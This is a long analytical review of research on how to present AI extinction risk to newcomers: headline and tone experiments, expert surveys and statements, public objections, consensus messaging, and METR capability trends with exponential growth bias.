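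The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The experiments randomly assigned thousands of people, so this is good evidence of a real effect. But the effect is small, and on a ten-point version of the same question it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

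Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, and found no consistent sign that it does. All groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. This agrees with a separate message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which existential risk was the weakest theme. A writer who opens with extinction may therefore find it harder to convince readers, but probably won't make them care less about current harms such as deepfakes.

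Headlines state a danger without explaining it, so this experiment can't show which explanation works best. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes another large experiment, which kept the danger the same and varied how it was presented. Tabi Ward led the study as an honours project, with 1,794 participants from the US, the UK and Australia. Each participant read one story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem.

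Every story increased concern, and stories about an individual victim increased it slightly more, by a statistically significant 0.06 points on the study's scale. Further analysis suggested that this was because people found those stories more vivid, though a figure caption in the post states that they found the other stories more vivid.

The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future, so a danger doesn't need to have happened already to hold people's attention. A primer could use a story like this as a hook, and the experiment suggests that a good hook adds a little to the effect of the same risk. It doesn't suggest that a hook can replace an explanation of how AI could get out of control, because none of the risks listed in the post involves loss of control.

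### Fear raised worry, but hope did as well on regulation

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, tested the effect of tone for her dissertation. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups, one of which was a control. The other three each read a different article explaining that AI is advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misuse them or they get out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce those risks, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

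| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Fear raised it most, then the mixed article, then hope |
| A federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised support; the differences between them were not significant |
| A six-month pause on some AI development | Fear had the strongest effect |
| Plans to read or talk about the risks | Fear and hope both strengthened them, by a small amount |

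The fear article had a particularly strong effect on extreme answers. Among its readers, 9% called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. But readers found this article less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear. A frightening opening can therefore raise concern on average while losing some readers who think the writer is exaggerating.

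Support for regulation was highest on average among readers of the hope article, but its lead over the other two articles could easily be chance. An automatic summary below Johanna's post therefore overstates the result when it states that a hopeful appeal creates greater support for regulation. People who felt more fear were also more likely to support regulation. Johanna attributes the hope article's performance at least partly to its credibility and to readers' belief that regulation would work. This makes sense, since people who are terrified of AI have little reason to want a law if they think no law could control it.

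The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence from comparing the articles. The experiment randomly assigned articles but not emotions, so people who felt afraid may have differed in other ways from people who read the same article calmly. The experiment also used only one article for each tone. The hope article told readers about possible solutions as well as putting them in a more cheerful mood, so its effect may have come from either.

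Johanna asks readers to interpret the results with some caution. It was her first study of this kind, and she had one summer to write it. She says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical analysis. The finding that fear raises perceived risk is the most reliable, because the same pattern appeared in all her measures of existential risk. The explanations of why each article worked would need to be tested in another study.

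The dissertation suggests that the best tone for a primer depends on its goal. Fear seems to work better for convincing people that the risk is high or that developers should pause. There is no good evidence that fear builds more support for regulation than hope does, and it somewhat reduces credibility. However, all three articles made roughly the same argument, so the study doesn't show which arguments work best.

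### Articles and videos, before and after

An earlier study by Alexia Georgiadis used real media items instead of texts written for an experiment. She conducted it for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about threats to humanity. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants recruited through Prolific. Participants answered questions, read a news article or watched a video about existential risk from AI, and then answered the questions again.

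Georgiadis asked participants to list the events most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, and counted it as a success if AI moved up the list or appeared on it for the first time. She also asked them to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction in that period.

By the first measure, awareness rose among 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. The average probability rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did, and women and people with a bachelor's degree moved more than others. Many of the people whose awareness rose supported government regulation of AI, but support for military involvement in its development did not increase.

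The rise of 6.8 points in Georgiadis's study is much larger than the 1.3 points in the AI Impacts poll. Her media items may well have been more persuasive, since a whole article or video can make a fuller case than a few numbered sentences. But she had no control group, and her participants had just seen something about AI causing extinction when a researcher asked them, for the second time, what might cause extinction. Some would have listed AI because it was fresh in their minds, and others could have guessed which answer the researcher hoped for.

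Another problem with the 40% figure is that it counts everyone whose awareness rose but doesn't subtract anyone whose awareness fell. By the same method, the AI Impacts poll would have a success rate of 20%, even though 15% of its participants moved the other way. The average change in probability is a better guide because it includes changes in both directions.

The videos and articles came from different outlets and may have made different arguments, so turning an article into a video would not necessarily add 4.8 points. Otto also reports that participants generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. Georgiadis did not investigate how long the effects lasted.

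A more recent study shows that a text can make people think worse of AI without clearly convincing them of its central claim about existential risk. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about safety testing, loss of human control, AI's effect on society and other topics.

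The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The data fit a worsening in participants' views of AI's overall effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change, and a decline in their confidence in safety testing about 37 times better. The result for loss of human control was inconclusive. One possible reason is that participants answered different questions on this topic before and after, which makes a change harder to detect. Another is that it is easier to persuade people that AI is bad for society than that humans could permanently lose control of it.

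The packet was a side test in a larger experiment by Hou and colleagues. The experiment mainly compared descriptions of AI that used human terms, such as how a system "thinks", with descriptions that avoided them. Using human terms had little or no effect on readers' opinions, at least right after reading. The researchers conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That doesn't contradict the dissertation on fear and hope, because its articles differed in substance as well as style.

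### Newcomers and experts at Harvard

The survey by Kestin and Soares at a Harvard book event in March 2026 is the best evidence on whether newcomers react differently from people who already know the arguments. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk by Soares, a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised objections and alternative views, and 13 minutes of questions from the audience. The 89 people whose answers the researchers could match included one who had heard nothing about the topic before. The others were:

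| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the overall effect look larger than it was. Participants chose from seven ranges, which the researchers converted to their midpoints, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to another. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

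The difference between newcomers and experts is more striking. A natural explanation is that people who already know an argument have little to learn from hearing it again. Newcomers don't seem to have had more room to move up, because the two groups had similar estimates before the event. But the 60% of newcomers who raised their estimates were only nine people, and the 20% of experts who lowered theirs were only two. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot may have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have beforehand.

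Self-selection is a bigger problem for applying the result to primers. Even the newcomers at this event arrived thinking catastrophe was about as likely as not, which makes them very different from readers who have never taken the idea seriously. Before the talk, 93% of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys.

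There was also no control group. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they disliked the talk, the matched answers would leave them out.

The Harvard event suggests that objections needn't reduce concern when someone answers them. In the AI Impacts poll, people who saw objections without replies mostly lowered their estimates, while most of the Harvard audience, who heard both objections and replies, either became more concerned or didn't change their minds. The studies differ in too many other ways to be confident that the replies explain this, but it would be easy to test by adding a reply to each objection in a primer.

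AI experts also seem hard to persuade, though not necessarily because they already know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI, or graduate training in it. It randomly assigned each of them to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither existential risk nor AI that outperforms human scientists. Concern rose slightly overall, but the rise wasn't statistically significant, and the warnings had about the same effect as the *Wired* article. Participants rated an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell as the most convincing, but it didn't clearly change their beliefs either.

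Field suggests that his participants had settled worldviews, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. He could also have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Many of these experts knew far more about AI than a primer's usual readers but were new to the case for existential risk, since 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name.

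## Does it help to begin with what experts say?

Most newcomers can't judge for themselves whether a future AI system is likely to have dangerous goals, but they can find out what better-informed people think. If many AI scientists believe that AI could cause human extinction, their belief is evidence of a risk, even to someone who doesn't follow their reasoning. It is also a reason to keep reading, even for someone who doubts that the scientists are right.

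The strength of the warning as evidence depends on how much more likely experts would be to give it if the danger were real. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that the danger is serious, and that experts would be five times as likely to give the warning if it is. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should then rise to about 9%. If she thinks they would give the warning either way, perhaps to attract investment, her estimate shouldn't change. She also shouldn't count three hundred signatures as three hundred separate warnings, because many of the signatories have read the same arguments and talked to each other.

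Opening with expert opinion assumes that readers trust the people named and consider them experts on this question. The second assumption is weaker, since people who train AI systems may not be good at forecasting, and many of the experts Field surveyed knew little about the main ideas in AI safety.

### Material that writers can cite

The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award for computer science, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google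 DeepMind.

The list of names is good evidence that some of the people who know AI best take the risk of extinction seriously. But the sentence they signed gives no probability, date or explanation, and the list can't show how many of their colleagues would have refused to sign. The press release's headline describes the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories didn't commit themselves to that, since someone can want governments to work on two risks without thinking they are equally large.

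Surveys give a better idea of how common the concern is. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random:

- the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" as a result of "future AI advances"
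- the probability of the same outcome as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems"
- the first question again, but only for the next 100 years

The median answer to the first question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note. The median for the second was 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the third.

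These answers aren't quite consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall, yet the median answer for loss of control was twice as high. Rounding may explain part of this. People tend to answer 5% or 10% rather than 7%, so a small shift in opinion can double the median.

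AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the first question was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three questions, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%. The mean is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very high answers. For example, if five researchers answered 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, the median would be 10% and the mean about 18%.

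Critics doubt that the respondents are typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view. About 40% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, in which case the true share would be about 20%. That is a large correction, but one AI researcher in five would still have a very serious worry.

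In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, gives reasons to expect a smaller bias. The 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part because they feared AI. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it makes the survey harder to present as expert testimony. If people who have hardly considered the question give the same typical answer as everyone else, that answer may not depend much on expertise.

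Since September 2026, writers have also been able to quote people inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* includes his qualification that the risk from present models is low. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

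Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. The interviewees' warnings are more vivid than a median estimate and come from people close to the technology, but they can't show what most of their colleagues think.

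Other warnings are about speed. More than 1,250 AI researchers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* quotes the letter's claim that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and Altman agreed. A writer can cite these as evidence that people in the industry think AI is developing too fast, but someone can want slower development without expecting extinction.

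### One survey, two impressions

A writer can make the same survey sound alarming or reassuring without changing a single figure. Here is an alarming version of the newest results:

> Half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. Their typical estimate has doubled in a year.

And here is a reassuring one:

> Nearly half of AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10%. Almost two thirds would be most optimistic if AI kept developing at its current speed or faster.

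The alarming version uses the median, which rose from 5% to 10%, and leaves out the mean, which rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The reassuring version leaves out the quarter of researchers who gave 25% or more. It also relies on readers thinking of 10% as small, although few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Its second sentence combines the 34% who preferred a faster pace with the 29% who preferred the current one, and omits the 34% who wanted a slower one.

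Both versions also hide who answered and what they meant. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited took part. Grace warns that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary, because the question also covers permanent disempowerment and some respondents seem to have had other outcomes in mind. A fairer summary would be:

In a survey from late 2024, half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. Nobody knows how accurate these guesses are, but 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety.

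This version is less striking than the alarming one, but readers who look up the survey won't feel misled. They will also find that 83% of the researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, such as deepfakes, compared with 46% who were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals.

### Why some Americans rejected the 2023 statement

When the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why. It then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by the reasons they gave, and a comment could contain more than one.

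| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of these people objected to the comparison, not necessarily to the concern. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others thought climate change was more urgent, which may be why 43.3% of the younger dissenters mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older ones. Quoting the whole sentence in a primer therefore invites readers to dispute whether AI is as bad as nuclear war, which the primer doesn't need to prove. Leaving out the comparison would avoid that dispute, but some readers might then think the experts were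 worried about job losses. Rethink Priorities suggests an experiment to test messages with and without the comparison.

Distrust of the signatories isn't on the list, but that doesn't prove that people trust them, because the researchers asked only about the sentence. The 59% is better evidence that most Americans find the claim acceptable than that famous names make it persuasive.

Citing famous names also doesn't answer most of the objections. One respondent couldn't see why people wouldn't just shut off the computer running a dangerous AI, and another thought AI was far from dangerous because Siri couldn't take dictation reliably. Answering the first requires explaining why switching the system off might be difficult, and answering the second requires evidence of progress, which was harder to give in 2023 than it is now. People may also give reasons that aren't the real source of their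 doubts, as Rethink Priorities points out, so answering these objections might not change their minds.

### What climate researchers learned about consensus messages

An expert-consensus message tells people how many experts hold a view in order to change what they believe. The standard example is that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues explain the effect of such messages with a "gateway belief" model. In this model, many people underestimate how much scientists agree, and correcting this makes them more likely to believe in human-caused climate change, worry about it and support action.

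Telling people that scientists agree changes what they think scientists believe much more than it changes what they believe themselves. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.55 standard deviations, but people's own belief in the facts by only 0.12. The average person who saw a message would therefore be at about the 71st percentile of people who had not seen one for perceived agreement, but only the 55th for belief.

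A later experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries had similar results. In *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2024), Večkalov and colleagues found an effect of 0.47 on perceived agreement among scientists and between 0.06 and 0.10 on beliefs about climate change. They found no direct effect on support for public action.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such numbers. In *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017), Dan Kahan reanalysed an early experiment by van der Linden's team. He found that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their own beliefs or their support for action. The team had relied on the fact that people who raised their estimate of scientific agreement also tended to become more concerned. But the two could rise together for some other reason, so this doesn't prove that the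 message caused the concern. The pooled experiments now provide decent evidence of a small effect on belief, which could be worthwhile if a single sentence reaches millions of people. The evidence that the message also increases support for policy is weaker.

### Does this carry over to AI?

About 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, while AI researchers give very different probabilities for AI risk. In the 2023 question about the next 100 years, the standard deviation of their answers was 22.2 percentage points, larger than the mean. The climate figure also raises nearly everyone's estimate of the agreement among scientists, because few people start above 97%. A typical figure for AI risk could alarm readers whose own estimate is lower and reassure those whose estimate is higher. This may be why expert opinion came last in the AI Impacts polls of the public.

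The finding that 72% of researchers want more AI safety research might make a better consensus message, though nobody seems to have tested it. That share is still far from 97%, but it is a clear majority, and the message doesn't give readers a risk estimate to compare with their own.

Familiarity could also weaken the effect. In the 27-country experiment, the climate message had more effect on people who were less familiar with it, and warnings about AI have recently been widely reported. In mid-September 2026, Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Expert warnings may therefore add less for the average reader than they did in 2023, though 22% to 33% of respondents still saw a very low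 risk or none.

Research on another unsettled question, whether intelligent life exists beyond Earth, gives a rough idea of what to expect. In *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life*, Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025) told 6,114 people that 58.2% of astrobiologists think such life probably exists. The participants had come through social media, and 95% already believed in it, a far higher share than among the experts. Among the 5,106 who remembered the figure correctly, average belief fell from 4.53 to 4.46 on a five-point scale, a change of 0.11 standard deviations. The share who were certain fell from about 61% to 56%, and the share answering "probably exists" rose by most of that difference.

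Eldadi and colleagues interpret this as resistance to expert opinion, but someone who already thinks aliens probably exist has no reason to change her mind on learning that most experts agree. The researchers also didn't ask participants to guess what percentage of experts hold this view, so we can't tell how many found the figure surprising.

The study had no control group, so even the small fall in belief is hard to interpret. Participants also became more likely, by 0.14 standard deviations, to say that their friends and family believe in intelligent aliens, although the message didn't mention friends or family. Some of the fall in participants' own belief could likewise come from being asked the same question twice. At most, the study suggests that a split among experts makes people slightly less certain. It can't show how a similar message would affect doubters, who are the people an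 AI risk primer most needs to reach.

### Do the experts have something to sell?

Some people who warn about AI also sell it, and they may have commercial motives for their warnings. A claim that a product could end civilisation may impress investors, and strict safety rules could burden small competitors more than large companies. A reader who suspects these motives will think that executives would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, so she has reason to give them little weight. Mary Phuong's interview with Palisade is open to the same suspicion because Google DeepMind pays her.

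Commercial interests could also lead companies to understate the danger. An executive who says his product might kill everyone risks new regulation, nervous customers and unhappy staff. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Coxon claims that executives sound measured in the press but express fear privately, although readers have only his word for what they say privately. A company also loses much less by calling for a slowdown than by slowing down. Irving told Reuters that Amodei's and Altman's position was inadequate, because companies could stop on their own.

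A better reply is that many of the people who are worried don't run AI companies. Bengio is a university professor, and Coxon gave up his job. In the 2023 survey, the median answer was at least 5% among both university and industry researchers. A resignation is good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence that the person is right. People who fear AI are also more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so even sincere warnings from safety teams don't come from a neutral sample.

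A primer can reduce the problem by naming academics and former employees first, and by saying when someone works for an AI company. The public may be less suspicious than critics expect. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026), an article on the Politico poll, reports that people consider researchers' warnings genuine. That may not be true of executives' warnings, or of some political groups, such as conservatives.

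### When the other side has experts too

A reader who accepts the case for AI risk on authority may abandon it when she finds an equally impressive authority on the other side. If she hears about Hinton and Bengio, she can easily find Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence. She may also find a study, cited by Portfolio, in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. That result is compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, because someone can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something else.

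A primer runs less of this risk if it claims less. "AI scientists think AI could kill everyone" sounds false to anyone who has read LeCun. "AI scientists disagree about whether AI could kill everyone, and about half of those surveyed put the chance of something that bad at 10% or more" remains true, and is still a good reason to read on. Grace makes a similar point about her surveys. She says people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be reassuring if true. Even if the researchers' guesses are poor forecasts, they show that this assumption is false.

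Disagreement among experts can itself be a reason for concern. If half the engineers who inspected a bridge saw at least a 10% chance of collapse, most drivers would take another route without waiting for the other half to agree. However, the comparison overstates AI researchers' authority, because engineers can learn from many bridges that stood and some that fell, and AI researchers have no past case of human extinction to learn from.

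Nobody seems to have tested whether an expert opening makes readers more receptive to experts on the other side. A researcher could randomly assign people to read the 2023 statement alone or with an added sentence about scientists who disagree, then have both groups read an article by a sceptical expert. If the article reduced concern less among people who had been told about the disagreement, that would be a practical reason to mention it at the start of a primer.

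## What must a reader accept to be moved by capability trends?

When a primer opens with a capability trend instead of expert warnings, readers can look at evidence themselves rather than trust other people's judgement. The writer shows what AI systems could do a few years ago and what they can do now, projects the trend forward, and asks readers to take seriously systems that don't exist yet.

Urban's Wait But Why post is the best-known early example. It starts with a figure standing on a graph of human progress, just before the line rises steeply. The figure doesn't know what is coming, because on a time graph "you can't see what's to your right" (Urban's English text, reproduced in the Japanese translation *AI革命*). One of the trends he measures is computing power. According to *The Path to Superintelligent AI* (2025), a summary of his post, computers went from a trillionth of human level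 in 1985 to a thousandth in 2015. That billionfold increase is about one doubling a year, a pace that would reach human level around 2025. Urban then imagines a system that works on its own intelligence. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, it goes from the level of a "village idiot" to Einstein's and far beyond, because each improvement makes the next one easier.

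In a recent 80,000 Hours podcast episode, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, for example, Rodriguez starts with a finding by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez extends this trend by arguing that each model could help build the next one sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

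To be moved by an opening like this, a reader has to accept three claims:

1. The measure tracks something important.
2. The trend will continue.
3. More capable systems will be more dangerous.

At best, the trend supports only two of the claims a reader must accept. If each new generation of systems scores higher on a wide range of tasks, the scores probably reflect a real ability, and a long, regular record of improvement is some reason to expect more. But measuring what systems can do doesn't show whether they will do things their makers don't want.

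The third claim is easy to miss. *The people who predicted exponential/escalating advancement in AI were always right*, a very short pitch posted on a forum, argues that AI gets smarter faster every year, so it will start getting "too smart, too fast" within a finite number of years. It gives no argument for danger beyond the word "too". The acceleration matters less than it seems, since steady growth would also reach any given level in a finite number of years, only later.

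### What a task length measures

The trend that writers now use most is METR's time horizon. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced it as a way to express AI ability in human terms. METR gives a system more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, and finds out how long each one takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to show how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which the chance is 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

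| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Time horizons are good material for a primer because everyone knows what an hour's work is like. But newcomers can easily misread a time horizon as the time a system can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. Rodriguez mentions Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude, its AI system, could work alone for more than 30 hours. For a Claude model from about the same time, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The two figures don't conflict, because Anthropic's is how long the system ran and METR's is how long a person would need.

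A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. METR agrees that the difference is large, and compares the AI systems to a new hire or a contractor who doesn't know the project. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the tasks cover only software and that 50% success is a low bar.

Results from real work suggest that the time horizon exaggerates how much of a job AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on research tasks inside AI companies to calculate that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. An estimate based on METR's measurements was 33 times the OpenAI figure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from her own organisation, Epoch AI,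 and none met the standard it expects of employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

However, AI is also improving at messier tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its systems' success on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. These are the company's own estimates, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that progress is limited to artificial tests. A primer can reasonably claim that AI is getting much better at programming and related research, but not that a 12-hour time horizon means AI can do a programmer's job for a day and a half.

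### Will the line continue?

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single time horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but one kind of error could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

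A reliable estimate of past growth doesn't show how long the growth will last. METR found that an exponential curve, in which the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. But it points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where growth will level off.

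Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some early progress may therefore have been easier than it looks on the chart.

Even experienced commentators disagree about whether progress is ahead of forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon far surpass people. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress was several months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's findings at Anthropic. That same month, Naam argued that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Mowshowitz compared how much AI speeds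 up research, while Naam compared the length of tasks AI can reliably finish. A newcomer who saw only one of these comparisons could badly misjudge the forecast's accuracy.

The most dramatic forecasts also assume that the acceleration will feed on itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if it does, but calls this a "naive extrapolation". Readers can't check the METR finding behind this calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If a primer opens with this figure, its readers must again partly trust experts.

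### Doubling and adding

Some readers may accept that a trend will continue but badly underestimate where it leads. Suppose AI systems can do tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. Someone who sees it grow from one hour to two might expect another hour every four months:

| Months from now | If the length doubles | If it grows by an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
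| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| 20 | 32 hours | 6 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 7 hours |

After two years, the correct answer is eight working days, but this reader expects less than one. The mistake is hard to notice early because the two columns differ by only an hour after eight months.

Psychologists call this tendency exponential growth bias. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it makes scenarios like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic and easy to dismiss, though the experiments they cite are not about AI. In the classic experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue fast-growing series of numbers. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the right answer, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Schonger and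 Sele (2021) for evidence that the bias affects highly educated people, even those who know about it.

Research from the coronavirus pandemic is more encouraging. Schonger and Sele found that people made smaller errors when they learned how long cases took to double instead of the daily growth rate. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that instructing Americans to avoid the bias made them expect faster growth and support social distancing more. The first finding suggests that a primer should give a doubling time, as METR does. It could also list the results for several dates, as in the table above, so that readers don't have to multiply.

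A low forecast isn't always a mistake. Ziegler and colleagues originally estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, one hour would become about 11 hours after two years, which is much closer to 7 than to 64. The correct answers in these experiments also depend on growth continuing at the same rate, which nobody can guarantee for AI. A reader who expects 7 hours may understand doubling but doubt that it will last.

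### How quickly a chart goes out of date

In March 2025, Ziegler and colleagues gave a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time. By May 2026, when Marcus wrote his criticism, the chart had reached about 16 hours, nearly 20 times as long. A primer that still used the 50-minute figure would have made AI look far less capable than it was.

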